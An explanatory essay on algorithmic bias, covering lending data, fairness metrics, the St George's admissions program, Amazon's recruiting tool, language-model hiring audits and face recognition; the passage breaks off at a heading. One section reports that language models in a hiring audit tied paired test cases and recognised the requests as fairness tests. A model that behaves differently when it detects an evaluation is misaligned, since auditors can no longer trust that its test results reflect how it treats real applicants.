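# How Data Collection Creates Unintended Bias, and Why Equal Numbers Do Not Make a Decision Just

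## How a dataset becomes a decision, and how fairness is measured

Algorithmic bias is systematic and unfair treatment by a computer system that gives members of one group worse results than members of another. These systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or a visit from the police, and most of them learn from examples. Developers collect records of past cases, called training data, and attach a label to each one, which is the answer the model should learn to reproduce. A learning algorithm then looks for patterns that connect the rest of each record with its label. If the records leave some people out or describe them badly, the model will usually give those people worse results, even if nobody intended it.

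In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Friedman and Nissenbaum reserve the word "bias" for discrimination that is both systematic and unfair, an early definition that is still useful. They illustrate it with an automated credit advisor. The advisor is biased if it marks down applicants with ethnic surnames, but not if it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, because a lender has good reason to care about that. If a random glitch corrupts the file of one applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname, that applicant is treated unfairly, but Friedman and Nissenbaum count this as an error, not bias, because the glitch could have affected anybody.

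Researchers have since tried to measure fairness by comparing approval rates or error rates between groups. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, liken this to the work of psychometricians, who have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s. Such comparisons have exposed some of the best-known cases of bias. They have also encouraged the hope, which is much harder to defend, that a developer can make a decision fair by equalising the right statistic.

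### From population to decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows a loan-approval system from data collection to deployment. The same stages apply to a hypothetical bank that wants a model to decide who gets small personal loans.

The bank first has to decide which people the model is for. If it chooses loan applicants because it has their files, it isn't getting a random sample, since lenders send offers to only some households and may discriminate when they screen people before any application. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy fairness criteria among applicants even when the process that made them applicants was unfair. Populations also differ by place and change over time, so files from Boston thirty years ago don't describe Indianapolis or today's Boston.

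The bank takes a sample from this population, but it can only sample people who have left records. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) counted 7 million American adults with no credit record and another 25 million whose files are too thin to score, out of 258 million. People without records are hard to count. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the US, published a widely cited estimate of their number, which it has since cut roughly in half. According to NASCUS's *CFPB Corrects Invisible Count as Millions Struggle to Shake Credit Limbo* (2025), its data lacked records containing only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts, so the bureau counted people with such records as having none.

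A sample that matches the population can still give less reliable results for a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a thousand files will contain about fifty of its members, which may be too few for a model to learn much from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes two requirements: the data should match the population, and they should include enough people from every group to give equally reliable results.

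The next step is to choose the features, the facts about each applicant that the model may use, such as income, occupation and past repayments. Credit files mostly record dealings with formal institutions. Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have, at least historically, relied more on informal lending, so someone who has reliably repaid neighbours for years may appear to the bank to have little repayment history.

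A model can still use information about race or sex after those fields are deleted from the data. Segregated housing, for example, makes a postcode informative about race. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) explains in its chapter *Classification* that many features, each only slightly correlated with a person's group, can together predict the group with high accuracy. A model trained without the group variable will then use other features as a substitute if that improves its predictions.

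To label past borrowers, a bank has to decide what counts as failing to repay. In one large Federal Reserve dataset that *Classification* analyses, a borrower fails by being 90 days late on any account, or by acquiring a public record item or a new collection account. A different rule would label some borrowers differently. A worse problem, known as selective labels, is that the bank can observe repayment only for people who got a loan. The bank can extrapolate from the applicants it approved to those it refused, which is risky where it never lent to anyone similar. It can also assume that everybody it refused would have defaulted, but then it uses old refusals as evidence for new ones. Or it can train the model on loan officers' past ratings of applicants instead of on repayment. This can introduce label bias. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, observe that biased assessments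 can create a difference in the data between two people who do not differ.

The learning algorithm now fits a model, usually by minimizing total error, and mistakes about a small group add little to that total. A single model also treats each feature as if it meant the same thing for everyone, but six months in a job may signal instability in one applicant and a recent move to the country in another. Engineering choices made for unrelated reasons can widen the gap in accuracy between groups. Suresh and Guttag cite work on compact models, which need less computing power but have limited capacity, so they preserve information about common features and lose more about rare ones.

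The model produces a score, here an estimated probability of repayment, and the bank must choose a threshold above which it lends. Suppose a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, a ratio *Classification* uses for illustration. Lending to someone who will repay with probability *p* is then profitable on average only if *p* is greater than 6 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 6/7, or about 0.86.

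Applying one threshold to everybody can shut out good borrowers in one group but not in another. Suppose 80% of the applicants in each of two groups would repay. In the first group, the records are good enough to identify exactly who would repay, and the bank lends to all of those people. In the second, the records don't help predict repayment, so every applicant gets the average score of 0.8. This is below the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses them all. The scores in both groups are as accurate as the records allow.

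Real differences in data quality are less extreme, but they matter a good deal. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of US consumer credit, found that widely used credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income consumers. Its economic model suggests that the random error in scores has a standard deviation about twice as large for minority consumers, and that this difference accounts for roughly half of the estimated disparity in access to credit. More advanced machine-learning models reproduced the pattern. The study therefore attributes the problem mainly to the credit reports rather than the scoring algorithms, and concludes that some groups may need better opportunities to build a credit record.

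The last step is the decision. A loan officer may trust the score too much, or follow it for some applicants and override it for others. The bank may start using the score for something else, such as setting interest rates. Each refusal also leaves one more person without a repayment record when the bank next collects data.

### Statistical and societal bias

Most of these gaps arise because the data misdescribe the people the bank deals with. Mitchell and colleagues call this statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or measurement error. They distinguish it from societal bias, where representative and accurate data record an objectionable state of affairs. The average Black American has less wealth and a lower income than the average white American. To the extent that past discrimination produced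 that difference, a bank with flawless records will still perpetuate the injustice by refusing Black applicants more often.

Gaps in a sample and flawed labels need different remedies, as Suresh and Guttag show with an invented example of two colleagues at a hospital. The first builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. Adding records of women who had heart attacks improves it. The second builds a model to rate job applicants from their CVs and from scores that human assessors gave them, and it rates women low. He also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes because every new record comes with a score from the same kind of assessor. More data filled the gap in the first model's sample but could not correct the second model's labels. It would not correct societal bias either, since a larger and more accurate sample of an unequal society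 still records its inequality.

Societies sometimes deliberately use less information than they have. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, even though it may still help predict default. Mitchell and colleagues treat this rule as a decision about how people ought to be evaluated, which has little to do with accuracy.

Fazelpour and Danks define bias, in its most neutral sense, as systematic deviation from some standard, so anyone who calls a model biased needs to say which standard they mean. The bank's model might match past repayment perfectly, and so be unbiased by a statistical standard, but still deviate from a moral one.

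Classifications of bias usually sort it by where it enters. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe three classes. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes older than the system. Their example is a loan program that gives applicants lower scores for living in poor neighbourhoods. Technical bias comes from the design and its constraints. Airline booking systems of the 1980s could show only two to five flights per screen, and travel agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen, so an airline's bookings depended heavily on how the system ranked its flights. Emergent bias appears only in use, typically when the users or their society no longer match what the designers assumed.

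Suresh and Guttag have seven classes, which follow the stages of development:

- historical bias, when accurate data about the world as it is or was lead to harm, as can happen when a program copies a school's past admissions decisions;
- representation bias, when the sample has too little of some group, such as dark-skinned women in a collection of face photographs;
- measurement bias, when a feature or label is a poor proxy, such as arrests for crimes or medical spending for illness, and also when the people assigning labels judge groups differently;
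- aggregation bias, from fitting one model to groups that need different ones;
- learning bias, from training choices that widen gaps in performance;
- evaluation bias, when the test data do not resemble the people on whom the model will be used;
- deployment bias, when people use the model in a way it was not built for.

The classes overlap, and a single system can suffer from several of them at once.

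### The measures

Nearly all fairness measures start from a confusion matrix, a table that compares what the model decided with what was true. For a lender that counts repayment as the "positive" outcome, the table sorts applicants into four cells: true positives (TP), who get the loan and would repay it; false positives (FP), who get the loan but would not repay it; false negatives (FN), who are refused but would have repaid; and true negatives (TN), who are refused and would not have repaid.

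Suppose the invented bank has 100 applicants in each of two groups. In the first group 40 would repay, and in the second 20 would. These shares, 40% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The bank approves 30 people in each group. In the first group 27 of them repay, and in the second 15 do.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (TP) | 27 | 15 |
| Approved, would not repay (FP) | 3 | 15 |
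| Refused, would repay (FN) | 13 | 5 |
| Refused, would not repay (TN) | 57 | 65 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these cells. The formulas follow *Classification* and *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the method page of the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

| Quantity | Formula | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 30% | 30% |
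| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 18.75% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 32.5% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 90% | 50% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 10% | 50% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 3% | 15% |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal approval rates: P(approved | group 1) = P(approved | group 2). The bank meets this requirement exactly. A looser version requires only that the lower rate be at least 80% of the higher. Some authors connect this version with a rule of thumb in American discrimination law.

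Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The bank meets neither requirement. Its false positive rate, the share of people it approves among those who would not repay, is 5% in the first group and 18.75% in the second. Its false negative rate, the share it rejects among those who would repay, is 32.5% in the first group and 25% in the second.

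The false discovery rate is the share of approved people the bank was wrong about. It has the same numerator as the false positive rate but a different denominator, so the two measure different things, though they are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, describes the false positive rate in words that fit the false discovery rate. In the example, the gap between the groups is much wider on the false discovery rate, at 10% against 50%. The false positive share divides the same number of mistakes by everyone in the group, whether or not they deserved approval.

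Calibration applies to the score before the bank turns it into a yes or no. A score is calibrated if people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups: P(repays | score *r*, group 1) = P(repays | score *r*, group 2). Under a stricter definition, that rate must also equal the score, so that 70% of the people scored 0.7 repay in each group.

Even when a score is calibrated, approved applicants in one group can repay more often than those in another. For example, a lender might approve everyone who scores above 0.5, which gives 30 approvals in each of two groups. In the first group, 20 of them scored 0.9 and 10 scored 0.6. In the second, 10 scored 0.9 and 20 scored 0.6. If the scores match actual repayment rates, 24 of the 30 repay in the first group (80%) and 21 in the second (70%).

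A bank could end up with repayment rates like 90% and 50% without malice, perhaps because it has more data on one group. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that picks carefully from a group it knows well and carelessly, at the same rate, from one it does not. The acceptance rates match, but the careless choices give the second group a poor track record. Creditworthy members of the invented bank's second group are still more likely to get a loan, with a 75% chance against 67.5% in the first group. However, half of the second group's borrowers have taken on a debt they will not repay, and whether approval helped them depends on how much default harms a borrower.

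A "positive" outcome is not always a good one. Lenders often build models to predict default, which makes default the positive outcome and a false positive a good borrower whom the bank refuses. With that coding, the false positive rates in the example become 32.5% and 25%, so the first group has the higher rate. A real bank also could not fill in the table, because it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. It can compute approval rates and false discovery rates from its own records, but to estimate false positive and false negative rates it has to guess about the applicants it refused.

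A bank has to choose between fairness measures, because an imperfect model cannot satisfy every measure when base rates differ between groups. The dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, made this problem widely known.

### Intent, and two kinds of complaint

None of these formulas includes the bank's intentions. That omission may not be a defect, even though people often think of discrimination as deliberate. Another chapter of the same textbook, *Relative notions of fairness*, sets out six accounts of why discrimination is wrong. It may rest on irrelevant traits, rely on needlessly coarse generalisations, express prejudice, demean people, penalise them for what they cannot control, or compound an earlier injustice. Only the objection from prejudice depends on what the decision-maker believes. Even whether a practice is demeaning depends on what it communicates about a group's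 standing, not on what the decision-maker thinks.

If the bank's model marks people down for something that has no bearing on repayment, and most of those people belong to one group, they have a complaint whether or not anyone planned it. The case is harder when the criterion does predict repayment, because people disagree about what equality of opportunity requires, and knowing that the bank meant well doesn't settle the disagreement. On a narrow view, the bank should treat applicants alike if they are alike now, and it does nothing wrong by refusing someone whose income is too low. On a more demanding view, it should discount differences that come from past injustice or misfortune, even if that makes its predictions somewhat less accurate. On the broadest view, society should be organised so that people of similar ability and ambition can do similarly well, and one bank can do only a little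 about that.

Intent still matters for blame, since a developer who could not have foreseen a gap is less to blame than one who built it in. But once somebody measures the gap, keeping the model running is a choice made with knowledge of its effects. Some critics object to the term "unintended bias" altogether. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the argument that the term makes the harms of oppressive systems look like accidental side effects, and so relieves people of responsibility. That is a fair warning about how companies can use the word "unintended", but it does not show that every harmful dataset had a culprit, and a developer who looks for one may miss a sampling error.

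American lending law has recently moved towards judging discrimination by intent. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other traits. Since 1977, the regulation under the act had referred to an "effects test", which covered practices with discriminatory results even where nobody meant to discriminate. In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that eliminates the test from 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau holds that the act does not cover unintended effects. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, opposes the change, and its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that fifty years of congressional, judicial and regulatory authority contradict the bureau's position. The outcome of this dispute affects what a lender is liable for, but does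 not settle whether the lender has wronged the person it refused.

A refused applicant can also object in two ways. A comparative complaint is that the bank treated them worse than someone with a similar case. A non-comparative complaint is that the bank treated them worse than it should treat anyone, for instance by using an inaccurate score or refusing to explain its decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes this distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who noted in 1974 that what a person is due only sometimes depends on how others fare.

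Either can arise without the other. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an online retailer charged less in certain ZIP codes because a competitor had shops there, and those ZIP codes were wealthier on average. Nobody is owed a discount on office supplies, so any complaint about the prices has to be comparative. For the reverse case, suppose the bank drops its model and holds a lottery in which 30% of each group win a loan. Among people who would repay, it approves 12 of 40 in the first group and 6 of 20 in the second. Among those who would not, it approves 18 of 60 in the first group and 24 of 80 in the second. Statistical parity and equalized odds both hold exactly. Every careful borrower who loses the draw can still object that the bank ignored everything relevant about them, and the fact that it ignored everyone else's record too does not answer that objection.

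In a subtler example from the encyclopedia, several people named Jamila in the training data happened to default, so the model rates applicants with that name as riskier. If the name were unrelated to race or any other sensitive trait, comparing groups by those traits would not reveal the problem, yet a Jamila who would have repaid would be denied a loan for no good reason. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that this kind of arbitrariness is not a moral concern in itself, but becomes one when every lender relies on the same model or the same flawed data, so that she cannot borrow anywhere.

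The measures defined here all compare groups by results alone. *Classification* concedes that the same difference in approval rates could come from a spiteful loan officer or from inequality that began long before anyone applied. The chapter still defends reporting error rates by group, because publishing them gives a bank an incentive to collect better data on the people it serves worst. If the bank tries this and the errors for one group stay high, it has to ask whether it should use a model for these decisions at all.

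## A medical school program that copied past admissions decisions

A bank that lacks good repayment data can train its model on loan officers' past ratings instead. St George's Hospital Medical School in London built an admissions program on a similar idea. In the 1970s its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began automating the first round of selection, in which staff read the written applications and chose whom to interview. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that staff rejected about three quarters of applicants at this stage, and that about 70% of those interviewed received an offer.

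Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies in how his colleagues judged applications. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, describes how he analysed the staff's choices and wrote a program to reproduce them. By 1979, after he had modified it, its results had a 90-95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

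The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. It then marked down everyone it classed as "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and women lost three points on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in late 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an office where an administrator, William Evans, was processing an application. Collier asked him to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. The 18-point increase equals the sum of the two penalties. Low scores were better, so the school would have interviewed the white man and rejected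 the woman.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. If they had done as well at interview as everybody else, about 40 of them would have received an offer. Hansard (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

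### When agreement counts as accuracy

The high correlation persuaded the school's administrators that a program could replace the human panel. But the correlation only showed that the program agreed with the panel, which was prejudiced.

Suppose a panel interviews 500 of 2,000 applicants and unfairly rejects 60 who should have been among them. A program that copies every decision matches the panel in all 2,000 cases and scores 100%. A fairer program would interview those 60 in place of 60 the panel chose, since only 500 interviews are available. Its decisions would differ from the panel's for 120 applicants, so it would score 94%. The fairer program is therefore less accurate when accuracy is measured by agreement with the panel. The test also could not have revealed the problem at St George's. If the school's figure is the share of matching decisions, as IEEE Spectrum describes it, a program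 without the bias could also have scored 94% and passed.

Franglen wrote his rules by hand, but a learning algorithm trained on the same decisions would have the same problem. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, that a learning algorithm has to treat its training examples as correct. If managers have rated disabled employees below equally good colleagues, a model trained on those ratings will repeat the mistake.

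St George's could have tested its program against a measure other than the panel's opinion, such as students' later exam results. That would have removed the panel's gradings from the labels, but the school had these results only for people it had admitted. This is the selective labels problem again, and it is worst for the applicants the panel had been refusing unfairly.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias and was "merely reflecting" what the school's selection system already contained. They have a point, since returning to the old panel would not have made admissions fairer. The program even made the discrimination easier to prove, because investigators could examine how its rules affected scores. But it applied the panel's typical prejudice to every applicant. Under the old system, an applicant might have had a better chance if an unusually fair-minded assessor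 read their form. IEEE Spectrum adds that many staff treated the program as unquestionable and never asked how it told applicants apart.

### What the school knew

Franglen said his aims were efficiency and consistency, and there is no need to doubt him. But he had to write a rule that marked people down for being non-Caucasian, so he almost certainly knew about it. When some staff who reviewed the program noticed that it used names and birthplaces, he assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Collier recalls telling him in 1986 that the program was illegal, to which Franglen replied, "It used to be worse."

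The staff whose decisions he copied may have had much less innocent reasons than his. Collier says that many of them were racist and sexist. He was writing more than thirty years later about colleagues who had ostracised him for reporting the school, but he also cites a confidential memo from the time. According to the memo, Evans raised the discrimination internally in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it quiet in case Collier heard about it.

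*Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports the school's claim that it did not know the program took race into account, and that nobody had raised the point when it reviewed the program. Lowry and Macpherson say that many staff did not know what the program contained, but that those who did know failed to report the bias.

It is therefore fair to call the bias unintended on Franglen's part, but not in the program's last two years, because by 1984 at least one manager had heard that the program discriminated and the school kept using it. The case also fits awkwardly into American law, which separates deliberate unequal treatment from neutral practices that have unequal effects, because a program can carry out other people's deliberate discrimination for someone who only wanted to save time. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the phrase "merely reflecting" should alarm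 anyone who has worried about that distinction.

### Why counting students did not reveal it

Before they learned about the program, Burke and Collier had studied discrimination at London's medical schools by counting students. Gulliver (2019), in *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, writes that they went through the names of final-year students at 11 schools, checked photographs where they could, and classed doubtful cases as European. St George's did well by this measure. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

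A headcount like this says little about how a school treats its applicants, because it also depends on who applies. Take two invented schools that each admit 100 people from 1,000 applicants:

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with non-European names | 200 | 50 |
| Admitted from this group | 12 (6%) | 5 (10%) |
| Other applicants | 800 | 950 |
| Admitted from this group | 88 (11%) | 95 (10%) |
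| Share of students with non-European names | 12% | 5% |

School A has more than twice the share of minority students, yet it admits minority applicants at a lower rate. Nobody could make this comparison for St George's, because the application form did not record ethnicity.

The headcount was also misleading because some students had entered through clearing, the process by which British universities fill their remaining places once exam results are out. Younge reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian students entered this way, compared with 11% of its Caucasian students. Many of the minority students who made the school look open had earned their places with exam grades, after the normal selection process had passed them over.

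The Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national form. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities required identifying them. Some applicants may well have feared that selectors would use their answers against them. But leaving the question out had not protected anyone at St George's, where the program inferred people's race and penalised them for it. The school had a racial classification of every applicant and could have used it to compare interview rates between groups.

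National monitoring of applicants by ethnicity began in 1990, which made better tests possible. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* found that these applicants fared significantly less well at 12 of the 28 British medical schools, and that schools made them fewer offers than other applicants with equivalent estimated grades. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names. Researchers could discover this only because they had both the surname and the applicant's own statement of ethnicity.

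A comparison can be too coarse even when the records are good. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million job applications that the American vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and models compared their play with that of at least 50 people already doing the job. The examples of a good candidate therefore came from past hiring decisions again, although pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model.

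Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. The ratio of the two rates was 0.90, and American regulators may investigate when it is below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of positions, which received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates the discrepancy with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the average looks fair. Bommasani and colleagues think they have underestimated the problem, because only 40% of applicants had reported their race and many positions had too few of these applicants to test.

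### Amazon's recruiting tool

At St George's, anyone who read the program could have found the rule about race and deleted it. Amazon had a harder problem with a recruiting tool it began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on interviews with five unnamed people who knew the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

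By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Barocas and Selbst had warned of a very similar problem in 2015, using the example of an employer that had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges.

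Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but they might still have sorted people by sex in some other way. Nobody can easily check 50,000 terms for every combination that hints at an applicant's sex. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon says its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

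Amazon's tool may have copied biased hiring decisions, as people often claim, but Dastin does not say what its models were learning to predict. If they were learning to predict whom Amazon had hired, they were copying its past choices, as at St George's. If they were only learning what a typical applicant's CV looked like, the shortage of women among the applicants could have produced the same result.

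### Language models that read CVs

An employer can now give CVs to a general-purpose language model that was not trained on the employer's past decisions. Such models learn from human writing, so they may share human employers' prejudices. Researchers test this much as Collier did at St George's, by changing an applicant's apparent race or sex and keeping the rest of the application the same.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of profiles each. The profiles in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white, and the task was to decide whether to call the candidate for a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly above the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with American employers. The models from 2024 onwards showed either no significant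 gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. The 2023 model also favoured men, while most later ones favoured women. The study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that whole generation.

The change probably comes more from later training than from the text the models were first trained on. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Some had been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and social norms. Given otherwise identical candidates, these models chose women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability. Across ten pairs of models with and without it, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates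 about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. The models without it treated groups more equally, but qualifications had almost no effect on their choices.

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the public training data of the Olmo 3 model family. In the safety part of the post-training data, examples that advocated equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This suggests, but does not prove, that the people who choose the corrective examples can also leave a group out.

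The direction of a model's bias can depend on its task. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in several versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. Part of that gap came from wording, because the male versions also used descriptions such as "technical" where the female versions used "understanding". Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

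Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent the models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as belonging to any group. They could still have missed small biases, especially in lending and triage.

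They also found a weakness in the method. When the models ranked two applications side by side that differed only in the candidate's race, or only in a hobby, they tied them every time. When the researchers asked the models afterwards what such a request was for, the usual answer was a test of fairness or bias. Collier could trust the two numbers on Evans's screen because Franglen's program scored a test case exactly as it scored a real applicant. With a current language model, an employer has to disguise the test, or compare the outcomes of real applicants whose race and sex the employer has recorded.

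## Face recognition and who is in the photographs

Amazon trained its recruiting tool on CVs it already had, most of them from men. The researchers who built the first large collections of face photographs could have looked more widely, but they also used the photographs that were easiest to get. This kind of sampling bias can arise without anyone excluding a group, because the sample fills up with people who are easy to record.

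Face recognition software estimates whether two photographs show the same person. In verification, it compares one photo with another, as at a passport gate. In identification, it compares one photo, called the probe, with a gallery of photos, such as police mugshots. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that developers train the software by showing a neural network pairs of photographs and adjusting it so that its similarity score rises when both show the same person and falls when they show different people. In use, the software reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold.

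Training a face recognition system requires several photographs of each person, taken at different ages and in different light, and each photograph must be labeled with the person's identity. Press photographs of famous people meet both needs at almost no cost. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early collection, contains faces from Yahoo! news stories, with names taken from the captions. A later collection, MS-Celeb-1M, contains ten million images of about 100,000 public figures. Such collections reflect the press's decisions about whom to photograph, and 77.5% of the images in Labeled Faces in the Wild show men.

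Researchers also used these collections as benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing systems. An unbalanced benchmark can hide a system's poor performance on the groups it underrepresents. Suppose a program is right about 99% of pictures of men and 90% of pictures of women. It scores 97% on a test with this mix of men and women, which looks excellent.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined the people in two newer benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience. The US government had released IJB-A as a geographically diverse collection. The researchers labelled one photo of each person using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

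They then built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this set, and lighter-skinned men, the largest group, made up 30.3%.

In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru used it to test three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. These were the error rates:

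| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but its figures are consistent only if the error rate is the share of each group that a system misclassified, which is how most readers have interpreted it.

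Photo quality could explain some of these gaps, since the European parliaments' portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin tones varied most. The three systems misclassified 23.8% to 36.0% of the darker-skinned women there, and at most 1.6% of the lighter-skinned men.

Unbalanced training data is a plausible cause of the errors, but the study could not show this because none of the companies had said what data they used. The study is nonetheless often cited as proof. Dark skin cannot be the whole explanation either, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rarer in the training data.

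Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found in *Actionable Auditing* that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Some of the improvement may be specific to this test, because the companies knew by then which photographs it used. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did much worse. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%, although their overall error rates were only 8.66% and 6.60%. Raji and Buolamwini make a good case that public comparison between groups gets companies to act, and this is one of the clearest successes of fairness measurement.

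The products tested in *Gender Shades* guessed a person's sex from a photo. Deciding whether two photos show the same person is a different task, and a system can be good at one and bad at the other. *Gender Shades* is therefore weak evidence about police face searches, for which there are now direct tests.

### Mirroring a population or learning about everyone in it

The parliamentary test set does not match the population of any country, and it would have been less useful if it did. As with the bank's loan files, matching the population and including enough people from each group are separate aims, and a developer may not be able to do both.

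Suppose 2% of a country's people belong to a minority, and a developer can afford to photograph 10,000 people. A sample that mirrors the country would include 200 members of the minority. If the software needs examples of about 2,000 people from a group before it can reliably tell members of that group apart, the sample has only a tenth of what it needs. To reach 2,000 while keeping the country's proportions, the developer would have to photograph 100,000 people, at ten times the cost. The developer could instead photograph 10,000 people and choose 2,000 of them from the minority.

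Oversampling a minority group makes the average error rate misleading. Suppose the group is 2% of the country but 20% of the sample, and the software errs on 1% of majority faces and 5% of minority faces. Its error rate is 1.8% in the sample but would be 1.08% in the country. A developer who oversamples a group has to report results for each group separately or weight them to match the population.

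A test also needs enough people from each group. A system that gets one in ten darker-skinned women wrong has about a 10% chance of making no mistakes when tested on one photo of each of the 22 in IJB-A. Anyone reading those results would conclude that the system works perfectly for darker-skinned women.

### Equal headcounts, different photographs

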